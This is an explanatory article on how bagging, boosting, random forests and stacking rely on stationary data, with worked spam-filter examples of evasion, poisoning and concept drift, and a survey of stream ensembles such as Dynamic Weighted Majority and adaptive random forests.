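# Why ensemble and boosting methods assume stationary data, and what happens when the target adapts to them

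## What do boosting and other ensembles do?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a predictor that combines the outputs of several models, called members. The members are usually fallible on their own, but a vote or an average often errs less than a typical member does. Most of the well-known methods, including boosting, stacking and bagging, date from around the 1990s, and random forests followed in 2001. The theorems and benchmark results published for these methods concerned accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. Some of the most common uses of ensembles, such as spam filtering and fraud detection, involve people who have a reason to change what they send.

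### Learning from labelled examples

*The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) illustrates supervised classification with an email filter. People label a collection of emails as spam or not spam, and a learning algorithm uses these training examples to produce a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to any email, including those outside the collection. The classifier's training error is the share of the training examples it gets wrong. The filter's owner cares about mistakes on other mail, and estimates them by keeping some labelled emails out of training as a test set and counting the classifier's mistakes on them.

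That estimate is useful only if later mail resembles the test set. The theory makes the resemblance exact by assuming that every example, a pair of an input x and a label y, is drawn independently from one distribution P. Independence means that someone who knows P can't predict the next email any better by looking at earlier ones. A single distribution means that the probability of each kind of email, with each label, stays the same from the first training example to the last message the filter handles. Data are stationary when the joint distribution of inputs and labels is the same in training and in use.

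### Members trained side by side

Many ensembles consist of decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the input ("does the phrase 'buy now' occur?", "is the sender in the address book?") that ends in a label. A few changes to the training examples can produce quite a different tree, and bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", exploits this instability. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) proposed a version that draws N examples at random from a training set of N, putting each one back before the next draw. Some examples therefore appear several times, and about a third do not appear at all. The algorithm trains a tree on this sample and repeats the procedure perhaps 50 times. It then combines the trees' outputs by vote, or by averaging if the target is a number.

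A small calculation shows why voting helps. Suppose that emails of a certain kind are spam 90 percent of the time, and that 60 percent of the trees call them spam. A single tree picked at random is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The majority always calls them spam and is right with probability 0.90, the best any classifier can do on those inputs. Breiman gives these figures and warns that aggregation can also turn poor classifiers into worse ones. If only 40 percent of the trees call these emails spam, a single tree is right 42 percent of the time and the majority only 10 percent. Voting therefore reduces errors when most trees favor the correct label for a kind of input, and increases them when most favor the wrong one.

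On six real data sets, bagging reduced error by 6 to 43 percent compared with a single tree. On heart-disease records, the error fell from 4.9 to 2.8 percent. Breiman set aside a random tenth of each data set for testing and averaged the results over 100 random splits, so the training and test data came from the same distribution. He found that bagging could make results slightly worse for stable methods, whose output changes little when the sample changes.

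Random forests, as described in *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), also give each tree its own resampled training set, but at every question in the flowchart the algorithm may choose from only a small random group of features, sometimes a single one. This makes the trees less alike. The forest's error depends on how accurate the individual trees are and how strongly their mistakes correlate. On a letter-recognition task with 26 classes, the individual trees erred on 19.8 percent of cases and the forest on 3.5 percent.

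### Members trained in sequence

Bagging trains each member independently, while boosting trains them in sequence, with each new member focusing on the mistakes of the earlier ones. Boosting starts with a weak learner, a learning method whose models are only somewhat better than chance. A typical model of this kind is the rule "If 'buy now' occurs, predict spam", which misses most spam but is still more accurate than a coin toss. The edge, written γ, is how far a model's error lies below one half. Kearns and Valiant asked in 1988 whether a weak learner could be turned into an arbitrarily accurate one, and Schapire showed the following year that it could.

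The best-known boosting method is AdaBoost. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) describes it in full. For m training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, AdaBoost runs as follows.

1. Give every example the same weight, D₁(i) = 1/m.
2. In round t, train the weak learner on the weighted examples. The result is a member hₜ that maps each input to +1 or −1.
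3. Add up the weights of the examples that hₜ gets wrong. The sum is its weighted error εₜ, and its edge is γₜ = ½ − εₜ.
4. Give hₜ the voting weight αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ). This is zero for a coin toss and grows as the error shrinks.
5. Multiply the weight of each example by exp(−αₜ) if hₜ got it right and by exp(αₜ) if hₜ got it wrong. Then divide by the total Zₜ, so that the weights again sum to 1. As one formula, Dₜ₊₁(i) = Dₜ(i) exp(−αₜ yᵢ hₜ(xᵢ)) / Zₜ.
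6. Return to step 2 until T rounds are complete. Classify a new input x by the sign of the sum of αₜhₜ(x) over all rounds.

In an example with ten emails, five of them spam, the first member h₁ is the "buy now" rule. It misclassifies emails 4, 5 and 6, so ε₁ = 0.30 and α₁ = ½ ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.42. The weight of each misclassified email rises from 0.100 to 0.100 × 1.53 = 0.153, and the weight of each of the other seven falls to 0.100 × 0.65 = 0.065. The new weights add up to 0.917, and dividing each by this total gives the weights for the next round.

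| Emails | True label | "Buy now" present | h₁ predicts | Weight of each before | Weight of each after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | spam | yes | spam (right) | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 4, 5 | spam | no | not spam (wrong) | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| 6 | not spam | yes | spam (wrong) | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | not spam | no | not spam (right) | 0.100 | 0.071 |

The three emails that h₁ got wrong now carry exactly half of the total weight. Every update leaves the latest member with a weighted error of one half, which is no better than guessing, so the weak learner has to find a different rule. Suppose it returns a rule h₂ that errs on emails 1, 2 and 7. Its weighted error is 3 × 0.071 = 0.21 and its voting weight is 0.65. After another update, suppose h₃ errs on emails 3, 8 and 9, which by then weigh 0.045 each. Its weighted error is 0.14 and its voting weight is 0.92. Each rule is wrong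 on three of the ten emails, but no two rules are wrong on the same email, and any two voting weights add up to more than the third. The ensemble therefore classifies all ten correctly. The three errors and voting weights match those in a toy example on points in a plane from Schapire's lecture slides, *Boosting*.

The "Ada" in AdaBoost is short for "adaptive" because the algorithm adapts to the errors of its weak learners, as Freund and Schapire (1999) explain in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*. Earlier boosting algorithms needed to know in advance a lower limit on the weak learner's edge. AdaBoost instead measures each member's error as it arrives and sets that member's voting weight accordingly. The ten emails and their labels stay the same throughout training, and only the weights on them change. For this reason, the 1997 paper by Freund and Schapire distinguishes P, the natural distribution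 the examples come from, from D, the distribution the learner controls, which covers only the stored training set. Once training ends, the members and their voting weights stay fixed, even if the mail changes.

Gradient boosting generalises the idea of reweighting examples by having each new model correct the running total of the earlier ones. The procedure in *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) starts with a constant prediction, such as the average of the training targets. At each step it calculates how the current prediction for each training example should change to reduce the loss fastest (the negative gradient of the loss). It fits a small tree to those corrections, chooses a step size and adds the tree to the total, leaving earlier trees unchanged. With squared error, the correction is the residual, so if the model predicts 7 and the true value is 10, the next tree's target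 for that example is 3. Other loss functions give other corrections, and AdaBoost corresponds to an exponential loss.

Gradient-boosted trees are commonly used on tabular data, such as account records or sensor readings. Yahoo and Yandex have used variants of them to rank search results.

### Members of different kinds

The members of an ensemble can be of different types. A simple ensemble might average the outputs of a tree, a neural network and a linear model. Stacking learns how to combine them. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) describes a scheme that holds back a single training example, trains the members on the rest and records their predictions for the missing example beside its true label. Repeating this for every example produces a second training set, in which the inputs are the members' predictions and the outputs are the true labels. A further model, trained on this second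 set, combines the members' predictions into a final one. If the tree tends to be wrong when it disagrees with the network, the combining model can learn that. Wolpert explicitly assumes that behaviour on held-out data is an accurate guide to behaviour on other questions.

### How the data can change

Suppose someone trains a spam filter in January and uses it for the rest of the year. The data are stationary if the mix of messages and the relation between messages and labels stay the same. Individual emails will still be new, but a test set from January will remain a fair guide to the filter's accuracy.

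Concept drift is a change in the data distribution over time that the model did not cause. For example, the owner might start shopping online and receive legitimate order confirmations containing "buy now", or might tire of a newsletter and start to consider it spam. The January filter gets worse in both cases, even though nobody is reacting to it.

A reactive target is a source of inputs that changes what it sends because of what the predictor does. For example, spammers who notice that messages with "buy now" get blocked will stop writing "buy now". The source can be a person, a program, or a model in training, and it may not be hostile. An honest shop might reword its newsletter to stay out of the spam folder. Drift and reaction can look identical from the mail alone, because the difference is whether the change would also have happened under a different filter.

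In evasion, the hostile form of reaction at the time of use, the attacker leaves the trained filter alone and alters an input so that the filter misclassifies it. In the ten-email example, suppose a spammer replaces "buy now" in email 3 with other words that leave h₂ and h₃ unaffected. The rule h₁ then votes "not spam", as h₃ already did wrongly, so "not spam" wins by 0.42 + 0.92 = 1.34 to 0.65. The same edit gets emails 1 and 2 through by 1.07 to 0.92, even though h₁ has the smallest vote.

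Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker changes or adds training data to make the learned model worse. A spammer with accounts at the email provider might mark spam as "not spam". If emails 1 and 2 carry that false label when training starts, the "buy now" rule is wrong on five emails out of ten. Its error is then one half, so its voting weight is ½ ln 1 = 0, and a useful rule no longer affects the vote.

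Theorists also classify adversaries by what they may respond to. An oblivious adversary may choose the worst possible data but fixes them without regard to the learner's actual moves, like a spammer who writes a year of messages in advance and sends them on schedule. An adaptive adversary responds to the learner's earlier moves or to the trained model, like a spammer who checks each morning which messages got through. In Freund and Schapire's 1997 paper, the part on boosting assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution P, while the part on online learning allows an adversary to set each round's losses after seeing how the learner has divided its weight among the available options.

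## Where do their accuracy guarantees need fixed data?

The accuracy guarantee for a boosted ensemble has two parts. The first covers the training examples, and its proof assumes nothing about where they came from. The second extends the result to new examples, and it needs the fixed distribution P. Distributions also appear in the definition of a weak learner, but for a different reason.

### What counts as a weak learner

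In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) considers a learner that receives labelled examples from a "fixed but unknown and arbitrary" distribution D. A class of labelling rules is strongly learnable if some efficient algorithm can, with high probability, reach any error above zero the user chooses, whatever D is. The class is weakly learnable if some efficient algorithm reaches an error slightly below one half, again whatever D is. Schapire answers Kearns and Valiant's question by showing that every weakly learnable class is also strongly learnable.

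The words "whatever D is" are essential to the proof. Kearns and Valiant had found a class of yes-or-no functions, the monotone ones, that algorithms can learn weakly but not strongly when every input is equally likely. Boosting therefore can't work with a learner that has an edge on one distribution only. It has to confront the weak learner with distributions on which earlier members do badly. Schapire's original method does this by filtering the stream of examples:

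1. Train h₁ on examples from D.
2. Filter the examples so that h₁ is wrong on half of them, and train h₂ on the result.
3. Keep only examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, and train h₃ on those.
4. Predict by majority vote of the three.

If each model errs with probability at most a on its training distribution, the three-way vote errs with probability at most 3a² − 2a³ on D. An error of 40 percent becomes 35.2 percent. The algorithm can then combine three such votes in another three-way vote, and so on. Five levels bring the error below 3 percent, using up to 243 weak models.

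The training distributions differ, but each is a filtered version of D, and the final error is also measured on D. D can be any distribution ("arbitrary"), but it must then stay the same ("fixed"). For spam, this means the theorem covers any mix of mail as long as the mix doesn't change.

### AdaBoost's error on the training set

AdaBoost works on a stored list of m examples, and a few lines of algebra can bound its training error. The ensemble's prediction is the sign of F(x) = Σ αₜhₜ(x), the weighted sum of votes.

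After T rounds of reweighting, the weight of example i is

D_{T+1}(i) = (1/m) · exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) / (Z₁Z₂…Z_T).

These weights sum to 1, so the average of exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) over the training set equals the product Z₁Z₂…Z_T. Whenever the ensemble gets example i wrong, yᵢF(xᵢ) is zero or negative and exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) is at least 1. The share of wrong examples can't exceed the average, which gives

training error ≤ Z₁Z₂…Z_T.

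Each Zₜ depends only on that round's weighted error. Correctly classified examples have total weight 1 − εₜ and shrink by the factor exp(−αₜ), and the others have total weight εₜ and grow by exp(αₜ). With AdaBoost's choice of αₜ, the sum is Zₜ = 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)) = √(1 − 4γₜ²), where γₜ is the edge. Since 1 − u ≤ exp(−u) for any u, this is at most exp(−2γₜ²), and so

training error ≤ exp(−2Σγₜ²).

Freund and Schapire proved this bound in 1997 by a slightly different route. If every member has an edge of γ = 0.1, meaning it is right on 60 percent of its examples by weight, the bound after 500 rounds is exp(−10), or about 0.000045. One mistake on a list of 20,000 examples would be an error of 0.00005, which is above the bound, so the ensemble makes no mistakes on a list of that length. The bound is weaker after a few rounds. In the ten-email example, the three values of Z are 0.917, 0.821 and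 0.686. Their product is 0.52, which allows five mistakes, although the ensemble makes none.

This derivation uses no probability distribution over emails. The examples could be a random sample, a year of mail in order of arrival, or a list that a spammer made up. The derivation requires only that the weak learner keep finding rules with an edge on the reweighted list, and its conclusion covers only the emails on that list.

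### From the training set to new examples

Low training error is weak evidence of accuracy on new examples, even when the data are stationary. *Explaining AdaBoost* (Schapire, 2013) describes an experiment on artificial data with 10,000 features, each +1 or −1, where the label was the majority of three particular features. Three algorithms minimised the same exponential loss on 1,000 training examples. AdaBoost with a weak learner that searched for the best single feature made no test errors after the third round. Neither ordinary gradient descent nor a version of AdaBoost that picked features at random got its test error much below 40 percent.

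The classical way to bridge this gap limits how flexible the classifier can be. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Freund and Schapire use a theorem of Vapnik's about m independent examples from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and the error under P differ by at most

2√[(d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(9/δ)) / m]

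for every classifier in a class of VC dimension d at once. They also show that if the members come from a class of dimension d₀ ≥ 2, the weighted votes of T members have dimension at most 2(d₀ + 1)(T + 1) log₂(e(T + 1)).

With d₀ = 2 and 500 members, this limit is about 31,000. With a million training examples, the bound then guarantees only that the two errors differ by less than about 0.80, which is useless. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed difference falls to 0.11. The bound also grows with the number of rounds, so it predicts that long runs of boosting will eventually overfit.

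The accuracy guarantees assume a fixed distribution P because they rely on Vapnik's theorem, which relates a classifier's training error to its error under P. The training error is the share of emails in the sample that the classifier gets wrong, and the error under P is the probability that it misclassifies an email drawn from P. The theorem can relate the two only because the sample also came from P.

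If later mail comes from a different distribution Q, the filter's error is the probability of the error region under Q, which the theorem does not limit. Suppose the region has probability 0.0001 under P. A spammer who sends only emails from that region raises the error on that spammer's mail to 100 percent, even though the filter is unchanged and the guarantee still holds for P.

### Vote margins

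In practice, boosting often overfits much less than the VC bound predicts. In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues boosted decision trees on a letter-recognition task. A single tree had a test error of 13.8 percent, and bagging 1,000 trees reduced it to 6.6 percent. With boosting, the training error was already zero after five trees, when the test error was 8.4 percent. The test error kept falling and reached 3.1 percent after 1,000 trees, when the ensemble contained more than two million nodes.

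Their explanation uses the vote margin, which is the weighted share of members voting for the right label minus the share voting for the most popular wrong label. It runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when the ensemble is right. After five rounds of boosting, every training example had a positive margin, but 7.7 percent had a margin below 0.5. Further boosting raised these low margins, and after 100 rounds none was below 0.5.

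One part of the theory again concerns only the training list, and the other needs P. In the first part, Schapire and colleagues extend the training-error bound to show that AdaBoost raises margins. The share of training examples with a margin of at most θ is no more than the product over rounds of 2√(εₜ^(1−θ)(1 − εₜ)^(1+θ)), which reduces to the earlier bound when θ = 0. With an edge of 0.1 in each of 500 rounds, at most 0.6 percent of the examples have a margin of 0.05 or less.

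The second part moves to new data. Suppose there are |H| possible members and the m training examples are independent draws from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weighted vote satisfies

error under P ≤ (share of training examples with margin ≤ θ) + a term of order √[(log m · log|H| / θ² + log(1/δ)) / m].

The number of rounds doesn't appear, so a long run of boosting costs nothing in this bound as long as the margins stay large.

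The proof replaces the full ensemble with a small committee of N members, picked at random in proportion to their voting weights.

1. On any given email, the committee's margin is usually close to the full ensemble's. It overshoots by more than θ/2 with probability at most exp(−Nθ²/8). This holds for every email, typical or not.
2. There are at most |H|^N possible committees. For all of them together, the share of training examples with a small margin is close to the probability of a small margin under P.
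3. The first argument, applied to the training examples, leads back from the committee to the full ensemble.

Only the second step needs the examples to come from P. The other two work one email at a time.

The bound is a poor guide to actual error rates. Schapire and colleagues call it very loose and calculate that, with a million possible members, it becomes meaningful only for training sets in the tens of thousands. Breiman challenged the margin theory with arc-gv, a boosting algorithm he designed that achieved higher margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data in almost every case. Reyzin and Schapire (2006) re-examined his experiments in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*. They suggested that arc-gv did worse because it tends to use more complex members and because, in some cases, it raised the smallest margin while lowering the margins overall. The margin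 theory explains why boosting can keep improving, but larger margins alone don't guarantee a better ensemble, even on stationary data.

A large vote margin means that small changes to the voting weights won't flip the prediction for an email, but it has little to do with how much the email itself must change to flip it. If every member of a spam filter looks for "buy now", a spam email containing the phrase has the maximum margin of +1. Removing the phrase changes every vote, and the margin becomes −1. None of these theorems bounds the evasion distance, which is the size of the smallest change to an input that flips the decision.

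### The adversary inside boosting

The theory of boosting describes it as a game against an opponent, so boosting may seem better prepared for one. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) starts from a mistake matrix, which has a row for each possible member and a column for each input, with a 1 where the member is wrong and a 0 where it is right. Here is the matrix for the three rules and ten emails of the earlier example, with one extra column for later use.

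| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 3, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ ("buy now") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One player chooses a mixture of rows and wants few mistakes. The other chooses a mixture of columns and wants many. The game is zero-sum, since one player's loss is the other's gain. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that it doesn't matter who has to announce a mixture first:

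min over row mixtures of the worst column's error = max over column mixtures of the best row's error.

The common number is called the value of the game, and for the ten original emails it is 1/3. If the row player gives each rule a third of the vote, no email has more than a third of the vote against it. If the column player spreads its weight evenly over emails 1 to 9, each rule is wrong on exactly a third of the weight.

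The theorem connects weak learning to voting. Suppose that for every weighting of the emails, some rule has an error of at most ½ − γ. Then the right-hand side of the equation is at most ½ − γ, so the left-hand side is too. This means that with some fixed set of voting weights, at most ½ − γ of the vote is wrong on any email, and the weighted majority classifies every email correctly with a margin of at least 2γ. In the example, γ is 1/6, and equal votes give every email a margin of at least 1/3. AdaBoost's weights after three rounds also classify all ten emails correctly, but the smallest margin is only about 0.08.

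The minimax theorem shows that such a vote exists, and boosting finds one by playing the game repeatedly. In each round the booster plays as the column player and shifts weight towards the emails that earlier rules got wrong. The weak learner then returns a rule that does well on the new weights. Freund and Schapire show that after enough rounds, more than half of the rules are right on any given input. The number of rounds needed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs, divided by γ². The proof uses a bound on regret, which compares the booster's results with those of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

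The booster is a demanding opponent because it can assign any weights to the emails and has access to each earlier rule's errors. But it can only weight the columns already in the matrix, so it can't change the words in an email or write a new one. Freund and Schapire first let the matrix cover every possible input, then note that in practice the booster has labels only for a training set. Any accuracy guarantee for other inputs then relies on VC theory, and therefore on P.

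The last column of the table represents email 3 after the spammer's edit, when only h₂ is still right. Ordinary boosting trains without this column. Adding it raises the value of the game from 1/3 to 1/2. If the column player puts half its weight on the edited email and half on email 1, each rule is wrong on exactly half the weight, so none of the three rules has an edge and no weighting of their votes gives a correct majority on all eleven emails. A weak learner trained on the edited email might find a fourth rule to deal with it, which is the idea behind methods that include altered inputs in the game.

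### Voting and averaging

The argument for bagging and random forests, which have no opponent in training, depends on their members making different mistakes. The oldest argument of this kind is Condorcet's 1785 proof about juries. He showed that if members decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and is almost certain to be right in a very large group. *Jury theorems* calls these premises independence and competence. With eleven independent members who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time.

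Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say independence is "notoriously violated" among human voters, and that assuming it leads to the conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Under premises they consider defensible, large crowds do better than small groups but are still fallible. Models trained on the same data have a similar problem, since an unusual input can mislead many of them at once.

The numbers change considerably if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 80 percent of emails are easy and 20 percent are hard, and each of eleven members classifies an easy email correctly with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.3. The members err independently given the type of email. A single member is still right 70 percent of the time overall.

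| Mail | One member right | Majority of eleven right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy emails only | 80% | 99% |
| Hard emails only | 30% | 8% |
| The usual mix | 70% | 81% |

On the usual mix of emails, the majority vote is right 81 percent of the time instead of 92, which is still clearly better than a single member. If a spammer sends only hard emails, the majority is right 8 percent of the time, which is worse than a single member, and adding more members would push that figure towards zero. The gain from voting therefore depends on the mix of inputs, which the sender can choose.

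For averages of numerical predictions there is an exact formula. Let J members each have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ², and dividing by J² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Ten uncorrelated members reduce the variance to a tenth. With ρ = 0.5, ten members reduce it only to 0.55σ², a slightly smaller reduction than two independent members would give. The variance stays above 0.5σ² no matter how many members the ensemble has. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, averaging also leaves the bias, the error in the members' typical prediction, unchanged. If all ten members overestimate a price by 20 dollars, their average is also 20 dollars too high.

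Breiman derived a related bound for random forests. For two labels, the forest's margin on an input is the share of trees that are right minus the share that are wrong, taken over all the trees the random procedure could grow. The strength s is the average of this margin over the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The forest is wrong when the margin falls below zero, which means at least s below its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens with probability at most the variance of the margin divided by s². The variance is in turn at most ρ̄(1 − s²), where ρ̄ is the average correlation between two trees' results, and so

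error ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²)/s².

If s = 0.6, so that trees are right 80 percent of the time on average, and ρ̄ = 0.2, the error is at most 36 percent. Breiman expected the bound to be loose and valued it mainly as a guide to design. He estimated s and ρ̄ by testing each tree on the training examples left out of its own sample. This requires no separate test set, but the estimates come entirely from the training data.

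Strength and correlation are both averages over a distribution, so they may not reveal the inputs that an attacker wants. Suppose that ten members are each wrong on 5 percent of emails. On one email in 10,000 all ten are wrong together, and on the rest their errors are independent. The correlation between two members' errors is then about 0.002, so anyone checking the ensemble would conclude that its members fail almost independently. But a spammer who finds one of the shared errors can send that email repeatedly. Low correlation on ordinary mail, though good evidence about that mail, gives almost no information about emails that someone has found by searching for shared errors.

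### Which version of the claim is exact?

The claim that ensembles assume stationary data is exactly true of the standard bounds on their error for new examples. The VC bound, the margin bound and Breiman's bound all limit error only on examples from the distribution that supplied the training data. The guarantee for a single decision tree depends on the same assumption, because Vapnik's theorem applies to any class of classifiers. An ensemble's advantage over a single member also depends on the distribution, as in the example of the hard emails.

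Accuracy guarantees for boosting don't always require independent examples. Bartlett and Traskin (2007), in *AdaBoost Is Consistent*, proved that AdaBoost's error approaches the lowest possible for any classifier as the number n of training examples grows, if training stops after n^(1−ε) rounds for some ε between 0 and 1. Lozano, Kulkarni and Schapire (2005) proved a similar result for a form of boosting that limits the total voting weight. Instead of independence, they assumed that the data are stationary and β-mixing (roughly, that events far apart in the sequence are almost independent). Their proof compares the sequence with independent blocks that have nearly the same distribution. For example, an email may resemble the one before it, as long as the overall pattern of the mail stays the same.

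The claim also doesn't hold for every method called boosting. *Optimal and Adaptive Algorithms for Online Boosting* (2015) studies learners that predict one example at a time and keep learning, where an adaptive adversary may choose the examples. A weak online learner with edge γ must, with high probability, make at most (½ − γ)T + S mistakes on any such sequence of T examples, where S is a fixed allowance for the early rounds. The booster combines many copies of this learner into one with a much lower error rate, without assuming any distribution over the examples. Instead of stationary data, it requires a weak learner that keeps its edge on every sequence an adversary might choose. The rules in the ten-email example fail this requirement if someone alternates email 1 with the edited email 3.

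## Can an ensemble keep up with data that changes by itself?

Ensembles are a standard tool for drifting data, even though the accuracy guarantees for boosting and random forests assume fixed data. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (Assis, Barddal and Enembreck, 2026) calls them the state of the art for classifying data streams, where examples keep arriving with no fixed end. *Tracking concept change with Incremental Boosting* (Grbovic and Vucetic) points out that ensemble methods typically assume a static training set that is complete when training starts, so the usual designs need some changes to handle streams. Stream ensembles drop that assumption. Because they have many members, an algorithm can add, remove or reweight one without changing the others.

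### Kinds of drift

The joint probability of an input and its label is P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), and either factor can change. Virtual drift changes only P(x), the mix of inputs, as when the owner of a spam filter joins a mailing list and starts to receive more mail of one kind. Real drift changes only P(y|x), the labelling rule, as when the owner tires of a newsletter and starts to consider it spam.

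Virtual drift alone can make a majority vote much less accurate. In the earlier example with eleven members, 20 percent of the emails were hard and the majority was right 81 percent of the time. If the hard share rises to 50 percent, the majority is right only 53 percent of the time, even though no email has changed its label. The old labelled examples are still correct after virtual drift, so they are worth keeping. After real drift, some of them have outdated labels, and members trained on those would learn the wrong rule.

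Drift also differs in its timing. It is sudden if a new state replaces the old one at once, gradual if it does so slowly, and incremental if the data pass through a series of intermediate states. Drift is recurring if an earlier state returns, as Christmas mail does every December.

### Dynamic Weighted Majority

*Dynamic Weighted Majority* (Kolter and Maloof, 2007) presents an ensemble of online learners, which update themselves after each labelled example. The ensemble starts with one member of weight 1 and checks its members' performance every p examples. It processes each example as follows.

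1. Collect a prediction from every member. At a check, multiply the weight of each member that is wrong by β, typically ½.
2. Predict the label with the most weight behind it.
3. At a check, rescale the weights so that the largest is 1, and remove members whose weight has fallen below a threshold such as 0.01.
4. If the ensemble's own prediction was wrong at a check, add a new member with weight 1.
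5. Train every member on the example.

Unlike AdaBoost's voting weights, these follow each member's recent record, and new members start without any habits from the old data.

Suppose that p is 500, the ensemble has 20 trained members of weight 1, and the labelling rule suddenly changes so that all 20 are wrong. At the first check, the algorithm halves their weights, rescales them back to 1 and adds a new member. The later checks go like this:

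| Examples since the change | Weight of each old member | Total for the 20 old members | Total for the new members | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | wrong, adds a second new member |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 5 | 2 | wrong, adds a third new member |
| 1,500 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 3 | right |

The Streaming Ensemble Algorithm (SEA), an earlier method, gives its members equal votes and replaces them one at a time. With 20 members and batches of 500, it would need at least 5,000 examples to recover from a change in the data. Kolter and Maloof call this a best case, because a new member may need more than 500 examples to learn the new rule.

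They also tested Dynamic Weighted Majority on artificial data. Each input had three numbers between 0 and 10, and the label depended on whether the first two added up to at most b. Over 50,000 examples, b changed from 8 to 9, then to 7, then to 9.5, and a tenth of the training labels were wrong. Just before the end of each period after the first, Dynamic Weighted Majority was right on 96 to 98 percent of test inputs, compared with 90 to 94 percent in the published results for SEA. It did almost as well as a single learner that they restarted at the exact moment of each change.

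This drift is mild. Moving b from 8 to 9 relabels only 8.5 percent of the inputs, and a classifier that had learned the first rule perfectly and never changed would still be right about 87 percent of the time under the last rule. On a harder task with real data, predicting a professor's preferences for meetings, the ensemble averaged 55 percent accuracy and a single learner averaged 52 percent. Accuracy fell sharply around semester boundaries.

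### Adaptive random forests

An adaptive random forest decides separately for each tree whether to replace it. When a labelled example arrives, every tree predicts its label and then trains on a random number of copies of the example, six on average. This imitates bagging without a stored training set. The trees choose from random groups of features, as in an ordinary random forest.

Every tree has two drift detectors. When the more sensitive one gives a warning, the algorithm starts to train a new tree in the background, which doesn't vote yet. If the second detector then signals drift, the new tree replaces the old one. Each tree's vote is proportional to its accuracy, so a tree that has begun to fail loses influence even before it is replaced.

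A common detector is ADWIN (adaptive windowing). It keeps a window of a tree's recent correct and incorrect predictions, and compares the tree's accuracy on the older and newer parts of the window for different possible splits. If the accuracies differ by more than a statistical threshold, for example 95 percent on the older part and 80 percent on the newer part, ADWIN signals a change and discards the older part.

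The trees themselves still rely on stable data for short periods. They are Hoeffding trees, which add a question at a leaf only when its measured advantage over the next-best question is at least

ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of examples at the leaf, R is the range of the measure and δ is the accepted chance of error. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, an advantage of 0.05 requires about 920 examples at that one leaf. The bound concerns an average over past examples, so it is a guide to later ones only if the data hold still while the leaf fills up. A stream ensemble replaces the assumption that data never change with the assumption that they change slowly compared with the time it takes to train a member.

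### What to do with old members

IBoost, a method by Grbovic and Vucetic, applies AdaBoost's exponential loss to a sliding window of recent examples. Each time a new example replaces the oldest one, the algorithm adjusts the voting weights of the existing members to reduce the loss on the window. If the ensemble misclassified the new example, the algorithm can also train another member on the reweighted window. It removes members whose voting weight turns negative.

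On the same artificial data, with a window of 200 examples and up to 200 members, two versions of IBoost reached 97.1 and 97.9 percent accuracy. AdaBoost, retrained from scratch on each window, reached 94.9 percent. The old members helped here because most labels stayed the same after each change. In the worked example for Dynamic Weighted Majority, the new rule contradicted every old member, so the old members only delayed recovery.

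The length of the window matters too. When Grbovic and Vucetic lengthened it from 200 to 2,000 examples, the overall accuracy of the more accurate version of IBoost rose from 97.9 to 98.5 percent, but its accuracy on the first 600 examples after a change fell from 92.5 to 88.4 percent.

Learn++.NSE, which Ryan Elwell and Robi Polikar introduced in 2011, is designed to benefit from recurring drift. It trains a new member on each batch of data, keeps all the earlier ones, and weights each member's vote mostly according to its errors on recent batches. A member trained on last December's mail can therefore lose its voting weight in spring and regain it the following winter. An adaptive random forest that has replaced its December trees has to learn the pattern again.

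### Adaptive forests and plain retraining

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) compared drift methods on 11 real data streams. Each model predicted an example before it received the label. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four forests on five of the streams. The first forest trained once, on the first 100 examples. The adaptive forest appears twice, once updated after every example and once in batches. The last forest retrained from scratch on all past data, on the same batch schedule.

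| Stream | Trained once | Adaptive, updated every time | Adaptive, updated in batches | Retrained on all past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 62.6 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 78.2 |
| Forest cover | 67.3 | 89.4 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| Insects, incremental drift | 19.3 | 58.7 | 56.8 | 55.0 |
| Weather | 72.8 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Rialto (ten classes) | 14.2 | 72.8 | 63.3 | 81.3 |

The adaptive forest was the most consistent method when it received every label immediately. When it was updated in batches, it did worse on all 11 streams, and the forest that retrained on everything beat it on eight of them. The batches ranged from 50 examples on most streams to 5,000 on the forest cover stream, where performance dropped most. This matters for spam and fraud, where a label may arrive only after a customer complains.

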